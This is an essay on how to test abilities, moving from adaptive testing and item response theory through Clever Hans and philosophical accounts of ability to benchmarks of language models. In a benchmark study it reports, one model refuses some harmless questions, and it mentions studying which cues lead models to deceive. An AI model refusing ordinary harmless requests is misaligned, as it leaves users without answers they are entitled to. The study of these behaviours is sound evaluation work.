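A test is adaptive when the examiner bases her questions on earlier answers, for example by asking a candidate to explain a joke he has just told. Such a test branches like a tree. If each answer is marked right or wrong, and right and wrong answers lead to different next questions, the number of possible paths doubles with each question. A 20-question test therefore has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, paths, and each candidate takes only one.

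If no question appears twice, this tree contains more than a million questions, but a cheat may need to memorise only 20 answers. If the examiner's rule leaves nothing to chance, everyone who gets every answer right sees the same 20 questions. A cheat who knows the rule can memorise the answers to those questions, so a predictable adaptive test is no harder to cheat on than a fixed one.

Choosing questions partly at random makes their sequence hard to predict. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that tests language models, picking each question at random from the five most useful ones. The researchers did this mainly to avoid relying too much on one type of question.

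Examiners adapt their questions to find out how difficult a task someone can manage, or which of several explanations of their answers is correct.

### Finding a subject's level

If the stranger has just discussed the news in French, the examiner learns nothing by asking him to say *bonjour*. If he has struggled to describe the weather, she learns little by giving him a legal treatise. Item response theory, a statistical theory of testing, makes this idea exact by placing people and questions on the same scale. A person has a level θ (theta) and a question has a difficulty *b*. In the simplest version, which Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, set out, the chance of a right answer is

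*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The number *a*, called the discrimination, measures how sharply a question separates stronger subjects from weaker ones. If we set it to 1, a person whose level equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Someone one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and someone three units below has about a 5% chance.

The information that a question carries about the person's level is

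*p* × (1 − *p*)

or *a*² times this when *a* isn't 1. It is greatest, at 0.25, when the person is as likely to be right as wrong, and it falls towards zero as the answer becomes predictable. For a subject at level 0, a question of difficulty 0 carries 0.25 and a question of difficulty 3 carries about 0.045, so the first is about 5.5 times as informative. Information adds up over questions, and the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimated level, is 1 divided by the square root of the total.

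In computerised adaptive testing, the computer estimates the subject's level, asks the question that gives the most information at that level, marks the answer and revises the estimate. It repeats this cycle until the standard error of the estimate is small enough or it reaches a maximum number of questions.

Suppose the examiner starts with a guess that the stranger is at level 0, with a standard error of 2. After each answer, she calculates his most likely level from her starting guess and all his answers so far, then asks a question of that difficulty.

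| Question | Difficulty | Answer | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | right | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | right | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | wrong | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | right | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.7 | wrong | 1.3 | 0.8 |

By the fifth question, the examiner has stopped asking easy questions, but her estimate of the test-taker's ability is still imprecise. To reduce the standard error to 0.3, she would need at least 44 questions in total, even if every one matched his level. If every question were three units above his level, she would need about 240.

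The best questions for weak subjects can be quite different from the best questions for strong ones. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) takes a set of multilingual arithmetic problems and compares the half that is most informative for models one unit below the middle of the scale with the half that is most informative for models one unit above it. On average, the two halves shared fewer than 40% of their questions, while two halves chosen at random would share about 50%.

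### The oral proficiency interview

Language examiners also adapt their questions without a computer. A certified tester talks with one candidate for 20 to 30 minutes in the oral proficiency interview of ACTFL, an American organisation for language teachers. The tester continuously adapts the conversation to the candidate's interests and abilities, and two people rate the result, according to Old Dominion University's *ACTFL Oral Proficiency Assessment*. ACTFL's *Oral Proficiency Interview (OPI)* says that the organisation provides no practice materials because the interview is meant to test unrehearsed speech.

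In a spoken French test, the tester begins with easy conversation to find the level of task the candidate can sustain, called the floor. She then sets harder tasks until his speech breaks down, which shows the ceiling. Suppose he describes his flat without difficulty and can also tell the story of how he found it. When she asks whether the city should limit rents, he starts searching for words, drops his verb endings and goes back to describing his own flat. She returns to easier subjects, then asks him to argue about something else, to check whether the trouble was with arguing in French or with housing policy. If his speech breaks down on both subjects, this suggests that he can tell a story in French but can't yet defend an opinion.

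A single wrong answer in a written test can be a slip, but in a spoken test the tester sees the candidate get stuck and can immediately try to help him recover. She can also interrupt a prepared speech. A candidate who has memorised five minutes about his holidays will have trouble if she asks what he would have done if the airline had gone bankrupt.

Because the tester invents her questions and judges the answers herself, the result could depend on who she is. Surface and Dierdorff (2004) compared raters of the ACTFL interview in 19 languages and found very high agreement. For a similar interview in American Sign Language, Gallaudet University reports a correlation of 0.90 between pairs of evaluators across 1,568 interviews.

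A high correlation means that evaluators put candidates in nearly the same order, but they may still assign different levels. If one evaluator always rated people one level lower than another, their ratings would correlate perfectly and never match. ACTFL testers held about 95% of official interviews by telephone when Swender (2003) described an earlier comparison of telephone and face-to-face interviews. The ratings in that comparison correlated, but fewer than 70% matched exactly, which matters to a candidate who needs a particular level for a job.

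Raters could also agree about something other than the ability to use the language in ordinary life. AELRC's *Oral Proficiency Testing Bibliography* summarises a review in which Liskin-Gasparro reports two main criticisms: that the evidence for the validity of ACTFL's guidelines is questionable, and that ACTFL overreaches when it says the interview can measure future performance in real life. The second criticism is reasonable, because a quiet conversation with a patient tester differs from dealing with an impatient landlord.

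### Separating rival explanations

A harder question doesn't help when the examiner is unsure how the subject produces the answers. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof for his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, and for other questioners. Onlookers could have set him harder sums, but as long as the questioner knew the answer, success wouldn't have shown whether Hans was calculating or picking up the answer from the questioner.

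In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes looking for conditions in which these explanations predicted different results. Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) quotes his account of one test. Von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and they asked Hans for the sum, which neither man could know. Hans was right in 3 of 31 tests, and in 29 of 31 when they repeated the tests knowing the answers.

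Hans was wrong in 28 of 31 tests when the questioners didn't know the answers. If he had been calculating, he should have been wrong only about twice, as he was when they did know. Each wrong answer was therefore about 14 times as likely if Hans depended on the questioners as it was if he could add. Another thousand correct answers in the usual conditions would not have helped to decide between the two explanations.

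Pfungst then had to find out how the answer reached the horse. Von Osten believed that Hans's hearing was so good that he could hear a question spoken only inwardly. To demonstrate this, he closed his own nose and mouth or covered the horse's ears, and 19 of 20 answers were then wrong. When Pfungst repeated these tests, Hans was often right even when he supposedly couldn't hear. Hans did just as well when Pfungst didn't put the question into words, so he had to be getting the cue later, while he was tapping.

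To test whether Hans saw the cue, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders and stood either out of sight or in view. Hans was right in 6% of the 35 tests in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so the difference can't be due to the blinders bothering him.

A less careful version of this experiment would have given the wrong result. Von Osten had first supplied small blinders, and in 39 of 108 tests with these, Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans was right in 72% of the doubtful tests but only 24% of those in which he definitely couldn't see. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as tests without sight, so Hans seemed to be right more than half the time without needing a visual cue.

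Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners unknowingly bent forward very slightly after setting a problem, which started Hans tapping, and jerked their heads up slightly when he reached the right number, which stopped him. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements deliberately, which let him produce any answer he liked, and by suppressing them, which made Hans fail. This is stronger evidence than the failures alone, because someone who can start and stop the behaviour at will has identified what controls it.

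According to the Center for Inquiry (2013), a scientific commission announced on 9 December 1904 that the horse Hans couldn't reason and that von Osten had trained him unintentionally. Karl Krall, a wealthy jeweller, rejected Pfungst's explanation and later inherited Hans. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that too many animal studies still pass peer review without proper controls for accidental cues.

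Some animals still succeed when researchers remove the cues. Kanzi, a bonobo, carried out spoken English commands in a long study, and the speaker stood behind a one-way mirror for trials 245 to 660. *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes* examines pairs of commands that reverse the roles of the same two things, so recognising the words is not enough to carry out both. In the 17 pairs where both commands came from behind the mirror, Kanzi got both right 11 times, one right five times and neither right once. The speaker's face or posture can't explain this result, though other people in the room might still have given him a cue.

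Pairs of sentences that share their words also exposed a shortcut in language models. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen studied models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Google's BERT, a leading model at the time, did well on the standard test, but McCoy and colleagues suspected it might be relying on simple rules, such as saying that the second sentence follows from the first if all its words appear in the first. On most questions on that test, this rule gives the same answer as understanding the sentences would.

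McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote a test, HANS, with many sentences for which the rule gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor", but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. On such questions, BERT and the other models did far worse than random guessing. When the researchers added similar examples to the training data, the models improved greatly, so the original training had probably encouraged them to use the rule.

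HANS is a fixed list of 30,000 examples, so it doesn't change while a model is answering. The researchers adapted between tests, by looking at what the models had already passed and asking what else could explain it. An examiner can do the same with the stranger. If she suspects that he is wearing an earpiece or has memorised the answers, more questions from her usual list wouldn't help. She can check for an earpiece by questioning him in a room that blocks radio signals, and for memorised answers by asking him to explain one in different words.

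### Adaptive tests of language models

Most recent adaptive tests of AI systems are designed to find a model's level with few questions. Choosing questions by difficulty requires estimating their difficulties from earlier results. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used the published results of 102 language models, and Li and colleagues used those of more than 3,000. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a private bank of medical questions that over 40,000 Chinese medical students had already answered.

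Zheng and colleagues gave 38 models all 2,815 questions in the bank, then tested them again adaptively until the standard error fell to about 0.3. The adaptive tests used 37 questions on average and cut the average time from nearly seven hours to about eight minutes. Estimates from the full and adaptive tests correlated at 0.988.

The strongest model, OpenAI's o1, needed 73 questions, while some weaker models needed only 23. The hardest question in the bank had a difficulty of 1.44, below o1's level of 2.25, so every question was too easy for o1 and, by the formula for information, provided less information about its level.

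The adaptive tests also ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full bank. This is surprising because several neighbouring models differed by only 0.01 on the full bank, far less than the standard error of 0.3, so we would expect some to change places by chance. Other researchers may not get a perfect ranking from so few questions.

Li and colleagues estimated models' levels on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, with an average of 41 questions instead of 5,600. When they ranked the models by estimated level instead of by the percentage of right answers, between 23% and 31% moved more than ten places, though ten places is a small move among more than 3,000 models.

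Two models that both got 83.3% on WinoGrande, another common-sense test, differed more. One received a level of 1.2 and the other 0.6, because the first did better on the harder questions. This couldn't happen in the simplest version of the theory, where two subjects who answer the same questions and get the same number right always receive the same level. Li and colleagues used a version that also estimates each question's discrimination and how often weak models get it right for the wrong reasons, such as by guessing. A right answer to an easily guessed question counts for less.

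Some evidence suggests that the extra detail helps. When Li and colleagues split WinoGrande's questions into random halves, rankings by level agreed better between the halves (correlation 0.981) than rankings by percentage correct did (0.943). Rankings by level also agreed better between two different tests of school mathematics (0.738 against 0.504).

Hofmann and colleagues separated the effect of scoring from that of choosing questions adaptively. They tested six models repeatedly during training and checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another of the same ability. With ten questions per benchmark, the prediction was off by 20 places on average when they drew questions at random and counted right answers. Scoring random questions by item response theory reduced the error to 14.1 places, and choosing the questions adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500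 questions, the three methods differed by less than one place.

Adaptive choice more clearly reduced random fluctuation between training stages, cutting it by more than half in tests of 50 or 100 questions. It also avoided faulty questions. On average, a random set of 100 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, contained 0.75 questions with a wrong official answer, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. Strong models are often marked wrong on such questions, so the questions separate strong models from weak ones poorly and the program seldom selects them.

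Balkır and colleagues extended adaptive testing to translations, summaries and other answers that are given a score rather than marked right or wrong. Their program ranks several models together and concentrates on pairs that are still hard to tell apart. Using 2% of the questions, it put about seven in eight pairs of models in the same order as the full benchmark, compared with about four in five when the same number of questions was chosen at random. When it ranked one model above another with at least 95% confidence, the ranking was correct 99% of the time. However, it reported about half of all pairs as ties, when only about a quarter were tied on the full benchmark.

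A carefully chosen fixed set of questions did nearly as well as the adaptive test when the new models resembled those the researchers had used to choose the questions. It sometimes failed badly with models from unfamiliar developers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the fixed set ranked three such models in roughly reverse order, while the adaptive test mostly ranked them correctly.

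These savings leave out the work of estimating the difficulties. Balkır and colleagues calculated that their method saves work overall only after about 70 evaluations on a dataset. They also stress that it predicts the result of the full benchmark, not whether the benchmark measures the ability people care about. If a French benchmark consisted entirely of Scrabble words, an adaptive version would use fewer questions but still wrongly identify Nigel Richards as an excellent French speaker.

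### What adaptive tests cannot avoid

The formula for choosing questions assumes that a single number describes the subject's ability, which is doubtful for French. Someone who can read Flaubert but can't order lunch has no single level. If the test began with reading questions, he would soon stop getting easy ones, and the test would never reveal that he can't order lunch. Zheng and colleagues warn that language models can similarly answer complex medical questions while missing basic facts that matter for safety.

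Testers can use several scales at once. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) reports that when a 100-question adaptive test with one scale was used to predict an AI agent's full score, the average error was 2.92 percentage points, about the same as the 2.94 for randomly chosen questions. A test with several scales reduced the error to 1.97. But testers still have to decide how many scales to use. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, also object that testers who use item response theory skip finding out which conditions affect performance.

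The scale also depends on who took the earlier tests. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to set both. The same paper warns that levels are comparable across groups only if the questions work in the same way for each group. A question that is hard for medical students may be easy for a language model for reasons unrelated to medical skill. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) used a scale based on only nine models. Removing one of them left the questions in much the same order of difficulty but changed their estimated difficulties more than the theory predicted.

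Scales can become outdated as models improve. Hofmann and colleagues note that if no earlier model solved any of a group of questions, the program treats them all as equally hard and can't pick the ones that would best test a stronger model. When Li and colleagues estimated question difficulties from models released before May 2024 and used those estimates to test later models, the average error in the estimated level rose from 0.084 to 0.126.

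Adaptive tests also give different subjects different questions. If one candidate discusses football and another discusses banking, an employer comparing their results has to trust that the examiner correctly judged how hard each conversation was. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 papers on shorter AI benchmarks, says that results are harder to compare and reproduce when models take different paths through a benchmark, and that the questions on a path may not represent the whole benchmark. It recommends keeping complete records of each path. Giving every model the same questions avoids the comparison problem, but *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that a fixed selection may give some models many uninformative questions and measure them less accurately.

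Finally, every adaptive test ends after a finite number of answers. Ling and colleagues note that separating two very close models may take almost the whole benchmark. Liu (2026) proves in *LLM Capability Limits* that, for a fully open-ended range of tasks, no finite number of adaptive questions reduces the worst possible error.

Adaptive choice helps only when earlier answers give some hint about which question to ask next. The faulty adding program described earlier gives no such hint, so Wu and colleagues' limit applies to adaptive tests too.

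## Why passing and failing do not carry equal weight

What a pass or a fail establishes depends on what the examiner means by "he can speak French". She could mean any of three claims, which differ in how many tasks the stranger must manage and in which settings. A setting is everything about the occasion except the task, such as the noise in the room, the wording of the instructions and how well he slept.

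| Claim | What would verify it | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| He succeeds at least once, on some task in some setting | One success | Failure on every task in every setting |
| He succeeds on every task | Success on every task | One failure |
| There is some setting in which he succeeds reliably | Reliable success in one setting | Unreliable performance in every setting |

When people say that someone knows French, they seldom mean that he succeeds at least once, since a tourist with a phrasebook can do that. They can't mean that he succeeds on every task, because even native speakers lose track of long sentences, so nobody would meet that standard. The claim that he succeeds reliably in some setting is much closer to ordinary usage. By that standard, Ryle's French speaker still knows French while drunk or asleep, provided that he copes when sober and awake. Harding and Sharadin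 think that AI researchers usually make this kind of claim when they say that a model can do something.

To support this claim, the examiner needs only a good sample of the stranger's French from one setting, though the sample leaves some chance of error. To refute it, she has to show that he would do badly in every setting. A fail rules out only the setting in which it happened, and she can always think of another in which he might do better, such as after lunch, with a friendlier examiner, or with the questions written down.

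This assumes that the pass was genuine, so the examiner still has to look for mimics before she trusts one.

### The interpreter and the witness

Suppose an employer needs a French interpreter for a criminal court. She knows the interpreter will work in a crowded courtroom for two hours at a time, with lawyers interrupting each other, and she can test a candidate under those conditions. If he gets 30 sentences in 100 wrong, she has good evidence that he can't do this job, and she doesn't need to search for a setting that would suit him better. The evidence is still good if he was tired during the test, because he will be tired at work too.

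Harding and Sharadin call this a "deployment-specific" ability, meaning one the subject has in the conditions of actual use. Fixing the setting in advance makes it much easier to conclude that the subject lacks the ability. The employer may also care about single mistakes. If she wants an interpreter who never drops the "not" from a confession, dropping it once shows that he doesn't meet her standard, but no number of correct translations could prove that he never will drop it.

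Failing a test is weak evidence that someone lacks an ability if they may have a reason to fail. Suppose an investigator is questioning a witness who was in the room when two men planned a robbery in French. He says he doesn't know any French, but if he is lying, he has a strong reason to fail any test of it. If he answers "I don't understand" to every question, she will know little more after ten thousand questions than she did after the first.

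A single success could reveal that he understands French. She might remark in French, in a level voice and without looking up, that he has left his headlights on. If he turns towards the car park, he probably understood her. She should choose a sentence with no words that resemble English ones, and decide beforehand which reaction would count, so that she doesn't mistake a fidget for understanding. The sentence should also be about as hard as the conversation he overheard, since someone who recognises *bonjour* might not have understood any of the plan.

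The witness could even reveal that he knows French by getting too many answers wrong. Suppose she reads him 50 French sentences and asks him to guess which of two pictures each one describes. Someone who knows no French should get about 25 right, and has about one chance in 300 of getting 15 or fewer. A score of 15 therefore suggests that he recognised many of the right answers and avoided them. She learns much less from a score of 25, because a careful liar could choose at random.

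### Whether a lucky success shows ability

The turn towards the car park would not be evidence of an ability if the witness had just heard a noise outside. But philosophers disagree about whether a lucky success can show an ability. Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, discusses Susie, a five-year-old who throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. If she hits it at three o'clock, some philosophers say she must have been able to, since she did. Others say that ability requires control, and Susie had no control over where her dart went.

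Both sides agree that one bullseye doesn't show a general ability to hit bullseyes, but they disagree about whether it shows the specific ability to hit this one with this throw.

Mandelkern once thought that ability required control, but changed his mind because of how people judge probabilities. Before Susie throws, people would naturally say there is a 0.1% chance that she will be able to hit the bullseye. If ability required control, they should say zero, because everyone knows that she has none. To check that people aren't just giving the chance that she *will* hit it, Mandelkern supposes that there is only a 50% chance that she throws. The chance that she will hit the bullseye is then 0.05%, but the chance that she is able to hit it still seems to be 0.1%. This is the chance that she would succeed if she tried, so he concludes that "she can hit it" means something close to "if she tries,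 she will".

Boylan's *Does Success Entail Ability?* defends the opposite view with a different player, who never misses the board but can't control which half he hits. He knows that his next dart will land in the top half or the bottom half. If success entailed ability, then either he can hit the top half with this throw or he can hit the bottom half with it, and neither seems true. Boylan then divides the board into a million numbered regions. By the same reasoning, there would be one particular region that the player can hit with this throw, which is hard to believe of someone so bad at darts.

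Kenny claimed, in a similar example, that someone about to draw a card from a shuffled pack is not able to draw a red one and not able to draw a black one. Mandelkern replies that this confuses what is false with what we are in no position to say. He thinks there is a 50% chance that the person is able to draw a red card, and the same chance for a black one, and that we hesitate to assert either because we don't know which card is on top. By the same reasoning, the bad player can hit one of the million regions, but nobody can say which. This is consistent, but it makes the player's ability much less impressive than the word suggests.

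*Ability, control, and chance* proposes that "ability" has a weaker and a stronger meaning, and that only the stronger requires control or reliability. This would explain why both sides have convincing examples. An examiner doesn't have to choose between them, because neither Boylan nor Mandelkern would award a language certificate for a lucky success. Boylan agrees that a player who has hit the bullseye was able to hit it on that throw, and Mandelkern agrees that this doesn't make anyone a good darts player.

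A single failure shows even less. *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility* develops an account on which abilities are fallible, so a golfer can miss a putt despite having the specific ability to hole it.

The more easily a success could have happened by luck, the weaker it is as evidence of an ability. A right answer to a yes-or-no question is weak evidence because a guess is right half the time. A relevant, detailed reply to an unexpected question is very strong evidence against luck, although the answer could still have been memorised.

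### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin use an imaginary language model called UNIFORM as an extreme case of luck. Language models build text out of tokens, which are words or parts of words. UNIFORM ignores its input and picks every token at random from its whole vocabulary. If it has 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token reply in French is about one in 10⁴⁷. Because the chance isn't zero, UNIFORM could produce any text that any language model has ever written. If a possible success were enough for ability, UNIFORM would be able to translate Proust and prove theorems. But Harding and Sharadin think that very few claims about what it can do are true.

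They conclude that an account of capabilities must make reliability matter, and they add two more requirements. The account must distinguish having a capability from showing it, because a model may fail with one set of instructions and succeed with another without having changed. It must also explain why coincidental successes don't count, even when there are many. In one of their examples, Kevin, the man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries, is really sorting the vases by their condition. If the forgeries in the test all happen to be the battered ones, he will get a perfect score.

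A prompt can produce the same kind of coincidence in a language model. If a user writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57", and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will be correct when it answers 57, but it has only followed the instruction. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 might also choose 57 by chance.

To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". More exactly, there must be at least one setting in which the model reliably succeeds on the tasks that it tries, and it counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing the task. The quotation marks matter, because they don't claim that a model has intentions. They suggest checking for "trying" by changing the input in two ways:

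1. If a tester changes something that matters to the task, the output should change.
2. If she changes something that doesn't matter to the task, the output should stay the same.

For addition, a tester might change 23 to 24, which changes the correct answer, and then write "plus" instead of "+", which doesn't. The table shows the results we would expect.

| Prompt | 24 instead of 23 | "Plus" instead of "+" | Is the model adding? |
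|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 57 | No |
| Answer every question with any number from 50 to 60. What is 23 + 34? | Any number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 | No |

A model can try and still get the answer wrong. If it always gave one less than the true sum, its answers would change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it would be trying to add and failing. A tester can use this pattern to distinguish a failed attempt from no attempt. Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, the tester gives the model many tasks in several settings and discards every output that isn't an attempt, whether right or wrong. The model has the capability if and only if it reliably succeeds on the remaining tasks in at least one setting.

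The procedure gives a sensible result for the witness. He says "I don't understand" whatever the investigator asks, so his replies are not attempts, and she should count them neither for nor against his knowing French. Harding and Sharadin also advise caution when only a narrow range of tasks is left after non-attempts are excluded, since a model could otherwise get credit for a capability by attempting almost nothing.

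The test for trying has limits, as its proponents admit. It can't distinguish two capabilities that produce the same behaviour in every setting, so it would not settle the dispute over Block's machine. It also requires changes that don't matter to the task. They think translation may have no such changes, because any change to a sentence may change how to translate it. A tester can partly avoid this problem by rewording the request instead of the sentence.

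### A model that never tries

The main objection concerns a subject that would succeed if it tried but can't try. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, revives an example that the philosopher Keith Lehrer published in 1968. Someone offers Larry a bowl of red sweets, but he has such a pathological aversion to them that he can't even try to take one. His arm works, so he would easily succeed if he tried. On the account that a person can do something if they would succeed by trying, Larry can take a sweet, but it seems that he can't.

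Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case. Suppose that developers train a model so thoroughly against writing hate speech that it never tries to, whatever anyone types. The training seems to have removed the ability, but it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They aren't sure there is a definite answer to whether it would, given how little they mean by "trying". Their procedure doesn't help, because the tester would throw away every output and have nothing left to judge.

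Mandelkern and Boylan proposed a possible repair in an earlier paper with Ginger Schultheis. On this view, a subject can do something if trying some available action would lead it to do that thing. This handles the case of a man who breathes normally only when he isn't thinking about it, because he would breathe normally if he tried to play the piano. Kittle argues that it doesn't solve Larry's problem. The repair also depends on what counts as available. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. By that standard, a diplomat who would never speak French under any pressure would count as unable to speak it, even though he is only unwilling.

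The objection is serious for the account as a definition, but less serious for its advice about testing. An evaluator who sees only refusals should report that she has no attempts to judge, rather than count the refusals as failures. How to get the model to attempt the task is a separate problem.

### Capabilities as dispositions

Voudouris and colleagues also start from what a system would do, but they ask how its chance of success changes as tasks become more demanding. They treat a capability as a disposition, like fragility. An engineer measures the fragility of a wine glass by increasing the force until it breaks and reporting that force, rather than by hitting it in a hundred arbitrary ways and reporting how often it broke.

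They think most AI benchmarks resemble the arbitrary hitting. Suppose you want to measure how hot a cup of tea is, but have no theory of heat. You dip in several glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with a single mark, then a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. You count how many liquids pass their marks, whether the chocolate melts and who flinches. If five of these eight things react, you could report "a temperature of 62.5%". The figure will tend to be higher for hotter tea, but it also depends on which objects you happened to use. A score of 62.5% on a collection of mathematics problems likewise depends on which problems happened to be included.

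A proper measurement would have four steps:

1. The tester says exactly what she is testing. A language model on its own is a different subject from the same model with a search engine and a filter that blocks some of its replies.
2. She proposes which features of a task affect success.
3. She measures those features before the test and without looking at how the system performs. If she called a problem hard just because systems fail it, she could not then explain their failures by its difficulty.
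4. She varies the features systematically and records how the probability of success changes.

For arithmetic, Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying the number of steps, the number of digits and how much carrying a sum requires. They write the result as

*p*(*v* | π, θ)

which is the probability of a correct answer *v*, given the features of the task π (pi) and the properties of the system θ (theta). The measurement is this whole relationship, or a figure taken from it, such as the largest number of steps at which the system still usually succeeds.

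To test the stranger's French, the examiner might vary the speed of a recording, the background noise and how rare the words are. Suppose the stranger follows nearly everything at 150 words a minute, about half at 200 and almost nothing at 250. His failures at 250 help to show where his ability runs out, which makes them much more informative than failures on a test that reports only a total.

Voudouris and colleagues separate features that make a task harder from features that make a subject more or less inclined to do it, such as a reward or a sign that someone is watching. They call a disposition that depends on incentives a propensity. The investigator would therefore have to vary the witness's incentives. If his French improved once speaking it could clear him of a charge, his earlier failures came from a lack of inclination. Harding and Sharadin draw a similar distinction by asking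 whether the subject tried, but their answer is a yes or no. Voudouris and colleagues produce a curve, which is more useful to an employer who wants to know how noisy the courtroom can get before the interpreter starts to make mistakes.

It is hard to know which features to vary. Voudouris and colleagues admit that there is no mature theory of what makes mathematical problems hard for language models, or of which cues lead them to deceive. They regard developing such a theory as the main scientific task ahead, and point out that early makers of thermometers also worked with wrong theories of heat. That is a fair defence of the research programme, but a tester who chooses the wrong features today will still get a misleading curve. The faulty adding program described earlier fails only on inputs between two particular values. A tester who plotted its success against digits, steps and carrying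 would see an almost perfect record everywhere, and could confidently extend the curve across the sums it gets wrong.

### Right once and right every time

A recent benchmark shows how much the three claims can differ for current AI systems. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as names, order or layout.

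The researchers asked each model every question six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, at least once in 16 answers (four to each question in a family), and in all 16 answers. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Single try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
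| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 86% of families. The weakest model in the table is almost as good as the strongest if it has to succeed at least once, but only about a fifth as good if it has to succeed every time.

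Kelly and colleagues conclude from the near-perfect "at least once" scores that leading models seldom fail because they lack the underlying capability. Those scores are weak evidence for this, just as one bullseye is weak evidence of Susie's ability. A model that guessed correctly a quarter of the time would get at least one of 16 answers right in 99% of families. The distribution of failures is better evidence. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a family, it usually did so on only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly all six times. Lucky guessing could not produce such reliable success on closely related tasks.

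The mistakes also tended to recur on the same questions. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only about 61% of the time, and the best five models did much better than that. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. Those models can solve puzzles of that kind, but something about that version makes them fail. A tester who had tried only the other three versions would have passed nearly all the models.

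Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure because a model has no good reason to refuse such harmless questions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries, which lowered its score for getting all 16 right from 67.4% to 63.0%. Counting refusals makes sense for a user who needs an answer, but on Harding and Sharadin's account a refusal is not an attempt, so it shouldn't count against the model's capability.

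The 86% does not measure how often models slip in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had got wrong. People each tried one version of a question once, rather than 16 times, without a calculator or other tools, and were right 91% of the time. If their slips were independent, they would get all 16 right only about a fifth of the time. Since the questions are easy for people, this is another reason not to say that an ability requires success on every task, though it may be reasonable to demand it of a system that will work unsupervised.

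People and models also made mistakes on different kinds of question. Among the questions the researchers first drafted, people were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. People were good at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest areas. Across 19 kinds of question, those that people found easier tended to be harder for models (rank correlation −0.64). A tester who followed Voudouris and colleagues' method but ranked her tasks by how hard people find them would therefore look for these models' limits on the wrong tasks.

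## Testing whether language models know a language

To find out whether a person notices the mistake in *les enfants joue dehors*, where the verb should be *jouent*, an examiner has to ask or wait for a reaction. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the examiner can also check whether it gives *jouent* a higher probability than *joue*, without asking it anything. Asking models and comparing their probabilities have led researchers to opposite conclusions about the same models.

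### Asking for a judgement

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested three OpenAI models on 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical. The models were two versions of GPT-3, known as davinci2 and davinci3, and an early version of ChatGPT. The sentences covered eight points of grammar, such as the order of adjectives and centre embedding, which places one clause inside another. The researchers asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence, for 2,400 answers in total. They also tested 80 native speakers, ten on each point of grammar.

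The models were right 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They answered "yes" to three quarters of the questions, and none of them beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Davinci3 answered "yes" 89% of the time. Its scores imply that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and about 83% of the ungrammatical ones, so grammaticality made only a small difference to its answers. The models were also inconsistent: on average, nearly two of a model's ten answers about a sentence differed from its most common answer. People did much better on the ungrammatical sentences, and their answers became more consistent with repetition.

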